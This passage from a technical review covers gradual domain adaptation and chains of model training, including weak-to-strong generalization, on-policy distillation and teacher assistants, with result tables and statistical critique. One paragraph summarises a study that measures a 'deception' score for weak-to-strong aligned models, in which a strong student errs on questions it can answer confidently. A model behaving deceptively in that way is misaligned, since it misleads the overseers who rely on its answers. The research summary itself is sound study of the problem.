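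| Intermediate structures | Accuracy on six sensors | Accuracy on the sensor nearest the fuselage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61–67% | 61% |
| Numbers 71, 201, 351 and 500 | 100% on all six | 36% |
| The same four plus number 251 | 36–52% | 36% |
| All 500 | 100% on all six | 100% |

Adding one structure to a chain that worked perfectly made it perform worse than having no intermediate structures. A classifier gets 36% accuracy by assigning every unlabelled example to the same kind of damage.

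Structure 251 lies in a region, from about 210 to 300, where small changes in shape alter the vibrations abruptly. Dardeno and colleagues located this region by comparing the main direction of variation in each structure's data with that in the next structure's, without using damage labels. The chain of four skips the region, and the full chain crosses it in very small steps. The chain of five includes one structure from the region, so it has to adapt to the unusual vibrations and then away from them.

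The sensor nearest the fuselage had several such regions. A chain of nine structures chosen for this sensor raised its accuracy to 88%, but the same chain reached only 38% on another sensor. All the sensors recorded the same physical change, so the best choice of structures depended on how the change appeared in each sensor's data.

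## Measured effects of adding intermediate steps

When Dardeno and colleagues added a fifth structure to a working chain of four, their classifier did worse than it did without a chain. Most experiments on the number of steps also change something else. An extra step may add new data or reduce the training time for the other steps, depending on what the experimenters hold fixed.

### A fixed number of examples per step

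Wang and colleagues looked for the best number of steps that their additive bound predicts. A run with T steps used T − 1 intermediate domains and the target, with n unlabelled examples in each. The intermediate domains came from a pool of data that followed the real change:

| Dataset | Source | Intermediate pool | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 5,000 upright | 42,000 at 0–60° | 10,000 at 60° |
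| Colour-shifted digits | 5,000 unshifted | 45,000 with 0 to 1 added to each pixel | 10,000 with 1 added |
| Yearbook photographs | 1,000 from 1905–1930 | 34,000 from 1931–2009 | 1,000 from 2010–2013 |
| Forest cover | 50,000 plots nearest water | 400,000 plots | 50,000 plots farthest from water |

For each dataset, they tried three values of n and averaged every result over 20 runs. The error on the target first fell as they added steps, then rose.

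The fall is hard to attribute to shorter steps alone. With n fixed, a run with T steps trains on nT unlabelled examples, so doubling the number of steps also doubles the data. With 1,000 photographs per domain, a two-step run on the yearbook data would use 2,000 of the 35,000 unlabelled photographs, and a twenty-step run would use 20,000. If every domain gets the same number of training passes, the twenty-step run also trains for ten times as long.

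The rise in error is stronger evidence because it happens even though each extra step shortens the average step and adds n examples. The extra round of pseudo-labelling must add more error than the shorter steps and additional data remove. If a fixed total of examples had to be divided among the steps, the error would probably start rising after fewer steps, because each step would also have fewer examples.

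Wang and colleagues present these curves as confirmation of their bound, but curves of this shape would appear whenever shorter steps reduce the harm from each shift while every round of self-training adds some error of its own. Comparing the location of the minimum with the one the bound predicts would be a stricter test. For a path of fixed length, the predicted minimum is at the same T for every n. They report that a best T exists for each n, but they do not compare it with their formula.

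### A fixed amount of training

Abnar, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild*, fixed the total amount of training instead. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and rotated, rescaled, shifted or blurred the target photographs. After training on the source, a network had 1,000 or 500 training updates to adapt, divided equally among the rounds of self-training. With 1,000 updates and ten rounds, each round would get 100.

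They compared two methods:

- *Iterative self-training* uses no intermediate domains. In each round, the current classifier labels target photographs, and the next classifier trains on the most confident labels. If some target photographs are only slightly altered, they tend to get confident labels first, which prepares the classifier for the harder ones.
- *GIFT* (Gradual Interpolation of Features toward Target) generates intermediate examples. It pairs source and target photographs, taking their predicted classes into account, and trains on the features (1 − λ)·source + λ·target. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the rounds, so each round is one step along a path.

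Accuracy rose with the number of rounds up to a threshold for both iterative self-training and GIFT. Beyond it, accuracy fell quickly with iterative self-training, but levelled off or declined slowly with GIFT. The threshold was lower when the network had 500 updates instead of 1,000.

Abnar and colleagues suggest that the decline may occur because errors in the pseudo-labels accumulate from round to round, or because each round has too few updates for the classifier to adapt properly. To separate these explanations, they ran another experiment with 100 updates per round, regardless of the number of rounds. If too few updates were the only cause, the decline should disappear.

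The decline disappeared for GIFT, which improved with more rounds on every alteration tested. Iterative self-training also kept improving on shifted photographs, but it still got worse on blurred ones. The blurred photographs were all equally blurred, so there were no easy examples to start from, and the unadapted classifier mislabelled about two-thirds of them. Accumulated errors are the more likely explanation for the decline on blurred photographs, while a shortage of training seems to explain most of the decline on shifted ones.

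This second experiment also has a limitation, because total training grows with the number of rounds. No design can avoid the problem completely, since changing the number of rounds also changes either the total training or the training per round.

The main results on CIFAR-10 show how much the training budget can matter. For the shifted photographs, the percentages give the range of shifts in the target, where 100% is half the image's width.

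| Alteration | No adaptation | Iterative, 1,000 updates in 5 rounds | Iterative, 500 updates in 2 rounds | GIFT, 1,000 updates in 20 rounds | GIFT, 500 updates in 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 38.0% | 39.6% | 40.8% | 43.6% | 41.8% |
| Rescaled | 55.9% | 57.8% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| Shifted by 0–100% | 55.1% | 80.8% | 62.9% | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| Shifted by 50–100% | 26.2% | 65.8% | 47.7% | 72.9% | 83.2% |
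| Blurred | 35.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% | 54.5% | 52.1% |

Iterative self-training lost about 18 points on both sets of shifted photographs when it had half the training and two rounds instead of five. GIFT also had half the training but kept its 20 rounds, so each had 25 updates instead of 50. It lost about two points on three of the alterations but gained six on rescaled photographs and ten on the heavily shifted ones. Neither explanation accounts for those gains. The tables give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether the gains are real.

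The order of the steps also mattered. Abnar and colleagues tested a version of GIFT that trained on all the interpolated examples at once, instead of moving gradually from source to target. Extra rounds helped this version much less. Similarly, on the yearbook photographs, gradual self-training did better than self-training on the same photographs in no order.

On datasets with natural shifts, extra rounds usually made little difference. Starting from the best available source classifier, Abnar and colleagues compared one round of self-training with the two methods that use several:

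| Target data | One round | Iterative self-training | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam pictures of office objects | 77.2% | 77.1% | 76.1% |
| Satellite images from other years | 53.0% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 96.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Drawings and other renditions of objects | 41.7% | 44.8% | 46.2% |

Only the renditions gained more than about one point.

### Given and generated steps

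GOAT, the method that generates domains along geodesics, failed on rotated digits when it had to cover the whole 45° without any given domain. He and colleagues also tested it with one to four given domains, spaced evenly between source and target. With g given domains and k generated ones in each gap, the number of steps is

T = (g + 1)(k + 1)

so four given domains make five steps on their own and 25 steps with four generated domains per gap. These are the accuracies on rotated digits, averaged over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

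| Given domains | None generated | 1 per gap | 2 per gap | 3 per gap | 4 per gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3 ± 1.9% | 55.2 ± 2.6% | 54.6 ± 1.6% | 57.1 ± 2.2% | 56.2 ± 1.9% |
| 2 | 61.6 ± 2.1% | 68.0 ± 1.4% | 67.0 ± 2.2% | 68.1 ± 2.2% | 70.3 ± 2.4% |
| 3 | 66.3 ± 2.0% | 74.0 ± 1.1% | 74.4 ± 1.8% | 73.2 ± 2.0% | 74.0 ± 2.3% |
| 4 | 75.5 ± 2.0% | 83.8 ± 2.0% | 84.0 ± 1.6% | 86.4 ± 2.0% | 82.7 ± 1.8% |

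If two averages have margins of a and b, the margin on their difference is roughly √(a² + b²). With margins of two points each, a difference must exceed about 2.8 points to stand out from the variation between runs.

The accuracy of ordinary gradual self-training rose with each additional given domain, from 50.3% with none to 75.5% with four, in increases of 4.7 to 9.2 points. The fourth domain produced the largest increase, so there is no sign of an optimum within the first five steps. Each given domain also added images at a new angle, so the amount of data and the number of steps increased together, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

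Generated domains helped only when at least two domains were given. The first generated domain in each gap then added between 6.4 and 8.3 points, well beyond the margins. With only one given domain, generated domains made no measurable difference. Going from one given domain to two narrowed the gaps from 22.5° to 15°, so the result fits the earlier explanation that straight lines between features approximate small rotations reasonably well but large ones poorly.

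Generating more than one domain per gap produced few clear differences. With four given domains, accuracy was 83.8%, 84.0%, 86.4% and 82.7% for one, two, three and four generated domains per gap. Of the six pairwise differences between these scores, only the drop from three to four generated domains exceeds its margin (3.7 points against 2.7). That drop may be a real effect of going from 20 to 25 steps. But with six comparisons it could also be chance, and accuracy rose slightly from three to four generated domains when two or three domains were given.

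He and colleagues write that GOAT consistently outperforms gradual self-training for a given number of real domains, except on rotated digits when there are none. Their table has further exceptions if every GOAT setting counts. With one real domain, three of the four settings scored below the 56.3% of ordinary gradual self-training, though the differences were within the margins of error.

The other datasets behaved differently. With four given domains, the results for 5 to 25 steps were:

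| Dataset | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 15 | T = 20 | T = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-shifted digits | 77.4 ± 7.2% | 84.4 ± 4.6% | 91.8 ± 1.8% | 91.0 ± 1.8% | 91.3 ± 1.2% |
| Yearbook photographs | 82.0 ± 1.4% | 82.8 ± 1.5% | 83.6 ± 1.5% | 82.4 ± 1.4% | 81.8 ± 1.6% |
| Forest cover | 67.7 ± 1.7% | 69.6 ± 2.1% | 68.1 ± 2.0% | 69.7 ± 1.2% | 69.4 ± 2.0% |

Accuracy on the colour-shifted digits levelled off at about 91% at 15 steps and had not fallen by 25 steps. In the other two rows, no difference exceeds its margin of error.

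The results on photographs do show a weak sign that too many steps lower accuracy. Accuracy fell when the number of generated domains per gap rose from three to four, whether one, two, three or four domains were given. The falls ranged from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and only the largest, with two given domains, exceeded its margin. If rises and falls were equally likely, four falls out of four would happen by chance about one time in sixteen.

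### The same number of steps from different domains

The results from He and colleagues also allow a comparison of different mixes of given and generated intermediate domains at the same number of steps. Five steps can come from four generated domains or four given ones. Ten steps can come from one given domain with four generated domains in each gap, or from four given domains with one generated domain in each gap.

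| Steps, T | Given domains | Generated per gap | Rotated digits | Colour-shifted digits | Yearbook photographs | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 47.5% | 79.1% | 74.2% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 75.5% | 77.4% | 82.0% | 67.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 56.2% | 85.3% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 83.8% | 84.4% | 82.8% | 69.6% |

On rotated digits, the chain with more given domains was 28 points better at both lengths. On the photographs, it was about eight points better. On the colour-shifted digits and forest data, the differences were within the margins of error, so generated domains were about as good as given ones. The colour shift is the change that straight lines follow almost exactly.

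The number of steps alone predicts accuracy poorly. On rotated digits, accuracy was 19 points higher with five steps through real data than with ten steps through mostly generated data. Part of this advantage may come from better features rather than a better path, because GOAT trains its encoder on the given domains before it generates any others.

Abnar and colleagues found a similar pattern on the two-moons dataset, a small artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped classes that rotate by 90°. The source classifier started at about 50% accuracy on the target. True intermediate data improved this accuracy about twice as much as GIFT's generated data.

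He and colleagues also compared gradual self-training with three established methods that adapt directly from source to target. With two given domains, gradual self-training reached 61.6% on rotated digits, compared with 51.6% for the best direct method. On the photographs, the scores were 77.0% and 73.8%. The results did not clearly differ on the colour-shifted digits or the forest data. The direct methods had the same labelled data but no intermediate data, so gradual self-training's higher scores could come from the extra steps, the extra examples or both.

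### Where to put a single step

One way to isolate the effect of step size is to move a single intermediate domain while keeping the number of steps and the amount of data fixed. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* reports such a test on digits, with an upright source, a target rotated by 60° and 2,000 images per domain.

The method in that paper trains a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns one distribution into another, instead of using pseudo-labels. The flow maps target examples back through the intermediate domain and the source to a set of Gaussian distributions, one for each class. The method then predicts the class whose Gaussian best fits the example.

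An intermediate domain at 30° gave higher average accuracy over five runs than one near either end:

| Angle of the intermediate domain | Size of the two steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6° | 8.6° and 51.4° | lower average, large variation between runs |
| 30° | 30° and 30° | higher average |
| 51.4° | 51.4° and 8.6° | lower average, large variation between runs |

Even the worst position for the intermediate domain was better than having none, and the choice of position mattered less than whether the domain was included. Removing the domain also removes its 2,000 images, so the comparison with no intermediate domain also changes the amount of data.

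The advantage of 30° supports using roughly equal steps and is consistent with the harm from a shift growing faster than its length. But the flow does not train on pseudo-labels, so this is only indirect evidence for gradual self-training, where the margin is the reason to prefer equal steps.

Intermediate domains can matter much more when the gap between source and target is large. On an artificial dataset with five classes, the normalizing flow classified 99.9% of the target data correctly with two intermediate domains and 18.1% without any, where guessing would get about 20%.

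Adding domains also greatly increases the computation this method needs. Training on K domains, including source and target, requires solving K(K + 1)/2 differential-equation problems, or six for three domains and 45 for nine, because each domain has to pass back through all the earlier ones. The paper recommends ordinary gradual self-training when many closely spaced domains are available.

### Extra steps without extra domains

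Some recent methods make the transition between neighbouring domains more gradual without generating any new examples. The dynamic weighting method of Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the additive bound, trains on both neighbours at once and minimises

(1 − ϱ) · loss on the earlier domain + ϱ · loss on the later domain

The weight ϱ rises to 1 in s equal increments. With s = 4, for example, the later domain counts for 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the loss.

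This amounts to a mixture path between neighbouring domains, since it changes the weight of examples without moving them. Mixing failed in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, where most of the target's pseudo-labels were wrong. Between close neighbours, most pseudo-labels are already right, so gradually increasing their weight is much less risky. The method also relabels every small batch with the latest classifier, instead of labelling a whole domain in advance.

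The group reports improvements of 0.9 to 11.2 points over the next-best method on its four main datasets. These improvements can't be attributed to the extra increments alone, because the method also changes the labelling. Training also makes the same number of passes at every value of ϱ, so doubling s doubles the amount of training.

Huang and colleagues argue that discrete steps accumulate errors and that a continuous flow avoids this. Their algorithm still goes through the given domains one at a time. Between each pair, it raises a coefficient from 0 to 1 in fixed increments, training the flow and then the encoder at each value. Users still have to choose how many domains to include and how finely to divide the transition between them.

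Their comparison also shows how much the set-up can affect the results. For ordinary gradual self-training, they list 83.8% on rotated digits and 73.5% on forest cover, while He et al. measured 75.5% and 67.7% with four given domains. These differences of six to eight points are about as large as the gain on rotated digits from adding one generated domain to each gap. We therefore can't find the best number of steps by comparing a short chain in one paper with a long chain in another.

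### Choosing the number of steps without target labels

The experiments above found the best number of steps using the true target labels, which a user of gradual domain adaptation does not have. He et al. use the most confident pseudo-labels on the target as a validation set and choose the number of generated domains that performs best on it.

This rewards agreement with the pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 examples in the validation set have wrong pseudo-labels. A classifier that gets all 1,000 right scores 90%, while one that repeats every mistake scores 100%. In the circle example, where the shortest path swaps the two classes, all the pseudo-labels would be wrong and the score would be 100% for any number of steps along that path.

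Keeping only confident examples in the set reduces the number of wrong labels, but it also removes many of the examples for which the number of steps, T, matters. Easy examples may get the same label after five steps as after twenty.

Scores also vary between runs. A margin of two points on an average of five runs corresponds to about 4.5 points on a single run, so one run at each setting could not reliably distinguish the 84.0% and 86.4% scores on rotated digits, even with perfect validation labels. The user would need to run each setting several times or accept that some settings are too close to rank.

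He et al. say that tuning is generally unnecessary because GOAT performs well across different numbers of generated domains. This is a fair description of the results on the photographs and the forest data, where choosing between one and four generated domains per gap never changed accuracy by more than three points. But the number matters more for the colour-shifted digits when few domains are given. With one given domain, accuracy ranged from 74.7% with one generated domain per gap to 85.3% with four.

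GOAT's published comparison with another method also benefits from choosing the setting after seeing the results. For rotated digits and the photographs, it uses GOAT's highest score among the four settings for each number of given domains. With four given domains, the score for rotated digits is 86.4%, but a user who chose a setting at random would expect 84.2%, the average of the four.

Confidence could help to decide where a step is needed. Abnar and colleagues grouped the shifted photographs by the size of the shift and tracked confidence and accuracy during training. The two followed very similar patterns, falling as the shift increased and improving first on the slightly shifted photographs. This suggests that a sharp fall in the classifier's confidence on the next domain, measured before training on it, would be a reason to look for an intermediate domain. However, a classifier can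 also be confident and wrong.

Other checks do not depend on pseudo-labels. Comparing data from neighbouring structures, as Dardeno and colleagues did, can show where a chain should take very small steps or skip a region. When a simulation can reproduce the shift, a user can also test different numbers of steps on the simulated data, which have true labels, before choosing one for the real target.

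The results from He and colleagues support starting with one generated domain per gap when at least two domains are given. This raised average accuracy on all four datasets, whether two, three or four domains were given. The twelve gains ranged from 0.2 to 10.7 points, and four exceeded their margins. Before adding more generated domains, it makes sense to check that each step has enough training, since the CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that insufficient training can be mistaken for having too many steps.

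## Spacing model sizes in a chain of training

A chain of training passes a skill from one model to the next, usually from a small model to larger ones. The task and data stay the same, so a step is the gap between the model that supplies the training signal (the teacher) and the model that learns from it (the student).

Researchers describe the gap between models by their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the computation spent on training them, or their accuracy on the task. The Wasserstein distance between domains does not measure this gap, because the data do not change. Going from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters is a 28-fold increase, however many sizes come between. Stops at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, for example, divide it into factors of 3, 2, 2.3 and 2. But no theorem links these factors to the loss that a step adds, so the bounds in the earlier sections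 can't be used to choose a step size here.

The student also brings abilities from its own earlier training, so it can become more accurate than its teacher. Users can only choose from the model sizes that developers release. For instance, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) put a model with 3 billion parameters (3B) between models of 0.5B and 7B, so the first step was a factor of 6 and the second a factor of 2.3.

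### The first chains, on chess puzzles

Having a small model train a larger one, which then trains a still larger one, is called bootstrapping. It is an old proposal in AI alignment: people would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, then use that model to align the next. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea on language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on correct answers, labelled new examples with it, and trained a larger model on those labels. Their measure of success was

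share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

where the ceiling is the accuracy that the same student reaches when it trains on correct answers.

In the chess task, the model had to find the best move in a puzzle. The share recovered could exceed 40% when the gap between teacher and student was small, but it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share, and their accuracy levelled off. Burns and colleagues therefore put two intermediate model sizes into each chain, making three steps. The chains recovered more than direct training did, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size.

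Bootstrapping brought only small gains on language-classification tasks and none on reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues find this intuitive, because on those tasks the share of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's ceiling that training recovered stayed constant or rose as the gap widened. But a constant share would still favour a chain. Suppose the teacher scores 40%, the final student's ceiling is 80% and every step recovers half of its gap. Direct training gives 60%. With an intermediate model whose ceiling is 60%, the intermediate model would reach 50% and the final student 65%. The chain would do no better than direct training only if the second step recovered a third of its gap or less.

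Either the share recovered rises steeply with the gap, or the intermediate model is a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests. In the same paper, larger students copied fewer of a small teacher's errors than smaller students did, which supports the second possibility. If the first step is short, the first student is smaller and so more likely to copy the teacher's errors, which then become labels for the next student.

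Burns and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping was worth investigating, but that simple bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

### Later chains that imitate the teacher

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) always used Mistral-7B as the final student. They trained it to prefer harmless answers using a weaker model's choices, while other data rewarded helpfulness. For each weak model, they tried every model between it and Mistral-7B as the single intermediate. Accuracy was higher with an intermediate model than without one.

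Yang and colleagues also measured what they call deception. The student answers some questions correctly when it trains for harmlessness alone but incorrectly when helpfulness competes with it. The deception score is the share of these errors that fall on questions the strong model can answer confidently and the weak model cannot. The score was consistently lower with an intermediate model, although they describe the improvement as limited. It counts errors and does not measure intent. The models also came from different families, so moving from one to the next changed the design and training data as well as the size.

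Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, found less benefit. They used weak models that talked like pirates and often got facts wrong, and passed the style through GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o-mini. The final models picked up the style well from three of the four weak models. But their answers to a set of factual questions scored only 2.9 to 5.3 out of 10 for content, compared with 7.1 to 7.6 when GPT-4o-mini learned from labels that a strong model had first rewritten. The chain reduced the loss of accuracy, but not enough. Somerstep and colleagues also argue that a student should have to beat the untrained strong model, not just its weak teacher.

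*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also used chess, with Qwen3 models. It compared direct training from a 0.6B teacher with a chain that ended at 14B. It ran both with and without a filter, a small network that predicts from the teacher's internal activations whether a label is correct. With the filter, the student trains only on the labels rated most likely to be correct.

| Method | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
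|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no filter | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Chain, no filter | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Direct, filtered | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |

At 14B, the chain gained one point without the filter and 4.1 points with it. The filtered chain's advantage grew along its length. At every size, filtering the direct teacher's labels helped more than adding intermediate models. Filtering also takes more work as the number of steps grows, because each new teacher needs its own filter, trained on puzzles with known answers.

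### On-policy distillation

In all these chains, the student imitates the teacher's answers or choices. On-policy distillation works differently, because the student practises on its own answers and the teacher only scores them. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used it on mathematics problems as follows:

1. The student writes a solution, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
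2. The teacher calculates how probable each of those tokens would have been if it had been writing the same solution.
3. Each token receives the reward log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is about −1.61. Training to increase this reward, averaged over the student's own writing, reduces the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's.

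Bao and colleagues taught the teacher the skill it passes on by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the ones that reach the correct answer. This takes a lot of computation for large models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), passing the result of reinforcement learning from a 1.5B model to a 7B model took only about four hours on eight graphics processors. The question for a chain is whether intermediate models improve this transfer.

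### Chains that did worse than direct transfer

Bao and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B. All of them first learned to follow basic instructions. For the chains, only the 0.5B model then went through reinforcement learning, which made it the expert. It taught a larger model, and the best version of each model taught the next. Some chains used every size and others skipped some.

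They compared each chain with direct transfer from the 0.5B expert to the same final student. They also repeated the comparison with a variant of the reward, which replaces the student's probability with the teacher's own probability from before its extra training. This rewards only the change that the training made to the teacher. The scores are the highest accuracy that each student reached on about 6,300 test problems:

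| Student | Before distillation | Direct | Chain | Direct, variant | Chain, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | about 53% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| 7B | about 61% | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 14B | about 73% | 77.7% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Every chain peaked below direct transfer, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. Bao and colleagues also gave the chains an advantage that would not exist in practice by choosing the best version of each intermediate model based on its accuracy on held-out problems with known answers.

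Direct transfer from the 0.5B expert raised the 14B student's accuracy by about five points, even though the expert solved only 39.8% of the problems and the student started at almost twice that. Reinforcement learning on the 14B model itself did much better, at about 87%, so using the small expert saves computation but gives lower accuracy.

### Why a higher-scoring teacher taught less well

The first intermediate model, with 1.5B parameters, scored 53.0%, 13 points more than the 0.5B expert. But its 3B student peaked one point lower than the expert's 3B student.

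The student's starting accuracy suggests why. The 3B student already scored about 53% before distillation, the same as its 1.5B teacher. The later links look similar: a 3B teacher at 60.4% taught a 7B student that started at about 61%, and a 7B teacher at about 70% or 71% taught a 14B student that started at about 73%. Much of an intermediate model's higher score therefore reflected ability that a larger student already had. Only the 0.5B expert gained its skill directly from reinforcement learning, and each later model had a copy of that skill. Bao and colleagues suggest that every stage may pass on only part of what the expert learned, but they have not tested this.

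They did test whether a teacher's score determines how well it teaches, by stopping the reinforcement learning of a 3B model early so that its score was close to that of a fully trained 1.5B model. Each then taught a 7B student:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, fully trained | 63.6% | 77.5% |
| 3B, stopped early | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| 3B, fully trained | 73.6% | 80.3% |

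The early 3B model scored higher than the 1.5B model but was a worse teacher by 3.7 points. Reinforcement learning had raised the 1.5B model's score by about 25 points and the early 3B model's by only about 13. The size of that gain alone does not explain which model teaches better either, because the fully trained 3B model had gained about 20 points and was the best teacher of the three.

Bao and colleagues summarise their results in a formula. With model sizes in billions of parameters, and for teachers no larger than the student,

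student's error ≈ 0.97 · (student size)^−0.30 · (teacher size)^0.27 · (teacher's error)^0.95

At equal accuracy, the smaller teacher is better. Replacing the 0.5B expert with the 1.5B chain model cuts the teacher's error from 60.2% to 47.0%, which lowers the predicted student error by 21%. But tripling the teacher's size raises the predicted student error by 34%, for a net increase of about 6%. By this formula, the 1.5B model would have needed about 56% accuracy to teach as well as the 0.5B expert.

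A 1.5B model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning scored 63.6%, well above that level. It raised the 3B student's score by 17.6 points, while the 0.5B expert raised it by 8.2. So a 1.5B teacher can be very useful to a 3B student, but the one the chain produced was not good enough.

Bao and colleagues used the chain results to fit the formula, so it doesn't independently explain the chains. The early 3B teacher is a better test because they left that result out of the fit. The formula predicted a peak of 74.1%, and the student reached 73.8%.

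### What single runs can show

Bao and colleagues ran every configuration once. A score of about 61% on 6,300 problems has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points from the choice of problems alone. If the errors of two models are independent, the chain's deficits of 1.0 points at 3B and 0.9 points at 14B are within the 95% margins on the difference, which are about 1.7 and 1.5 points. At 7B, the deficits ranged from 1.4 to 2.7 points, and only the larger ones exceed the margin of about 1.6 points.

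These margins are probably somewhat too wide because both models were compared on the same problems, but they also leave out the variation between training runs, which a single run can't measure. Bao and colleagues report that preliminary reruns of on-policy distillation varied less than those of reinforcement learning, but they give no range.

All eight chains, five with the original reward and three with the variant, fell below direct transfer. If chance alone decided each result, this would happen one time in 256. But the results are not independent, because every chain starts from the same 0.5B expert and some are compared with the same direct run. For instance, an unusually good direct run at 7B would make every 7B chain with the original reward look bad.

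The results are therefore good evidence that intermediate models bring no large gain in this setting. They are weaker evidence that chains do harm, because the small differences between longer and shorter chains could easily be noise. A chain also needs several rounds of training where direct transfer needs one, so direct transfer would be preferable even if both performed equally well.

### From large models to small ones

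Knowledge distillation usually runs in the opposite direction, from a large teacher to a small student that can run on a phone or a sensor. The student learns from both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities for each class. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) found in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* that the accuracy of a two-layer student first rose and then fell as they increased the teacher's size. They suggest that the student lacks the capacity to mimic a very complex teacher, and that a larger teacher's more confident probabilities carry less information about which classes resemble each other.

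Their remedy is a teacher assistant, a medium-sized model that learns from the teacher and then trains the student. They tested it on three collections of photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with two kinds of network:

| Network and data | No distillation | Direct distillation | One assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, CIFAR-10 | 70.16% | 72.57% | 73.51% |
| Plain, CIFAR-100 | 41.09% | 44.57% | 44.92% |
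| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 88.52% | 88.65% | 88.98% |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 61.37% | 61.41% | 61.82% |
| Residual, ImageNet | 65.20% | 66.60% | 67.36% |

The assistant helped in all five comparisons, adding between 0.3 and 0.9 points, but no single gain is convincing alone. The gains are about as small as the chain losses in the on-policy experiments, and each CIFAR figure is the best test score from 120 trials with different settings.

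Between a ten-layer teacher and a two-layer student, a four-layer assistant did better than one with six layers, the midpoint in size, or one with eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues observe that the four-layer network is closest to the midpoint in accuracy, and they recommend choosing an assistant that way. They also write that an assistant of any size improves on direct distillation, but in their CIFAR-100 results an eight-layer assistant gave 44.28%, slightly less than the 44.57% from direct distillation.

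They then tried every path from ten layers to two through the even sizes. For the two-layer student, the full path through eight, six and four layers did best, at 45.14%. That is 0.6 points above direct distillation but only 0.2 above using a single four-layer assistant, so one assistant was enough to get most of the gain.

Mirzadeh and colleagues bound the error that a student adds when it learns from n examples by a term proportional to 1/n^α plus an approximation error. The exponent α lies between ½ and 1 and is smaller when the gap between teacher and student is larger. Suppose n is 50,000 and the constants are equal. One direct step with α = 0.5 adds 0.0045. Two shorter steps add 0.0030 in total with α = 0.6, but 0.0052 with α = 0.55. Two steps are better only if halving the gap raises α by more than about 0.064. As with domains, extra steps help only if the harm from a gap grows fast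 enough with its size. They do not measure α, and they assume that the approximation errors of the two short steps add up to no more than that of the long one.

Son, Na and colleagues (2020) argue in *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* that errors build up along a chain of assistants because each model learns only from the one before it. They instead train every model on all the larger ones at once. With the same model sizes, the two-layer student reached 48.92% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.14% for the ordinary chain. This 3.8-point improvement is several times what the assistants had added in the ordinary chain, though some of it may come from having several teachers. The on-policy chains did not use this method, which would mean keeping the 0.5B expert as a second teacher at every stage.

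*MiCoTA* (2025) applies assistants to language models that write out long chains of reasoning. The assistant produces reasoning of intermediate length, so that a small student does not have to learn from a large model's much longer solutions. Each step changes the length of the training examples as well as the model size.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | How the student learns | Effect of intermediate models |
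|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | chess | imitation | clear gain, larger for larger students |
| Burns and colleagues | language classification, reward modelling | imitation | small gain, no gain |
| Yang and colleagues | harmless answers | the teacher's preferences | gain |
| Somerstep and colleagues | speaking style | imitation | some protection of accuracy |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | chess | imitation | +0.5 to +3.1 points, or +1.5 to +4.1 with a filter |
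| Bao and colleagues | mathematics | on-policy distillation | −0.5 to −2.7 points |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | photographs, large model to small | imitation and correct labels | +0.3 to +0.9 points with one assistant |

The size of the gap alone cannot explain the disagreement. The chess chain from 0.6B to 14B covered a factor of 23 and gained accuracy, while the mathematics chain covered a factor of 28 and lost accuracy.

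The task matters. Burns and colleagues used the same model family and basic method on all their tasks, but only chess showed a clear benefit. Chess was also the task on which direct training got worse as the gap widened. Label quality matters too, since Uzunoğlu and colleagues got different results from the same chain with and without their filter.

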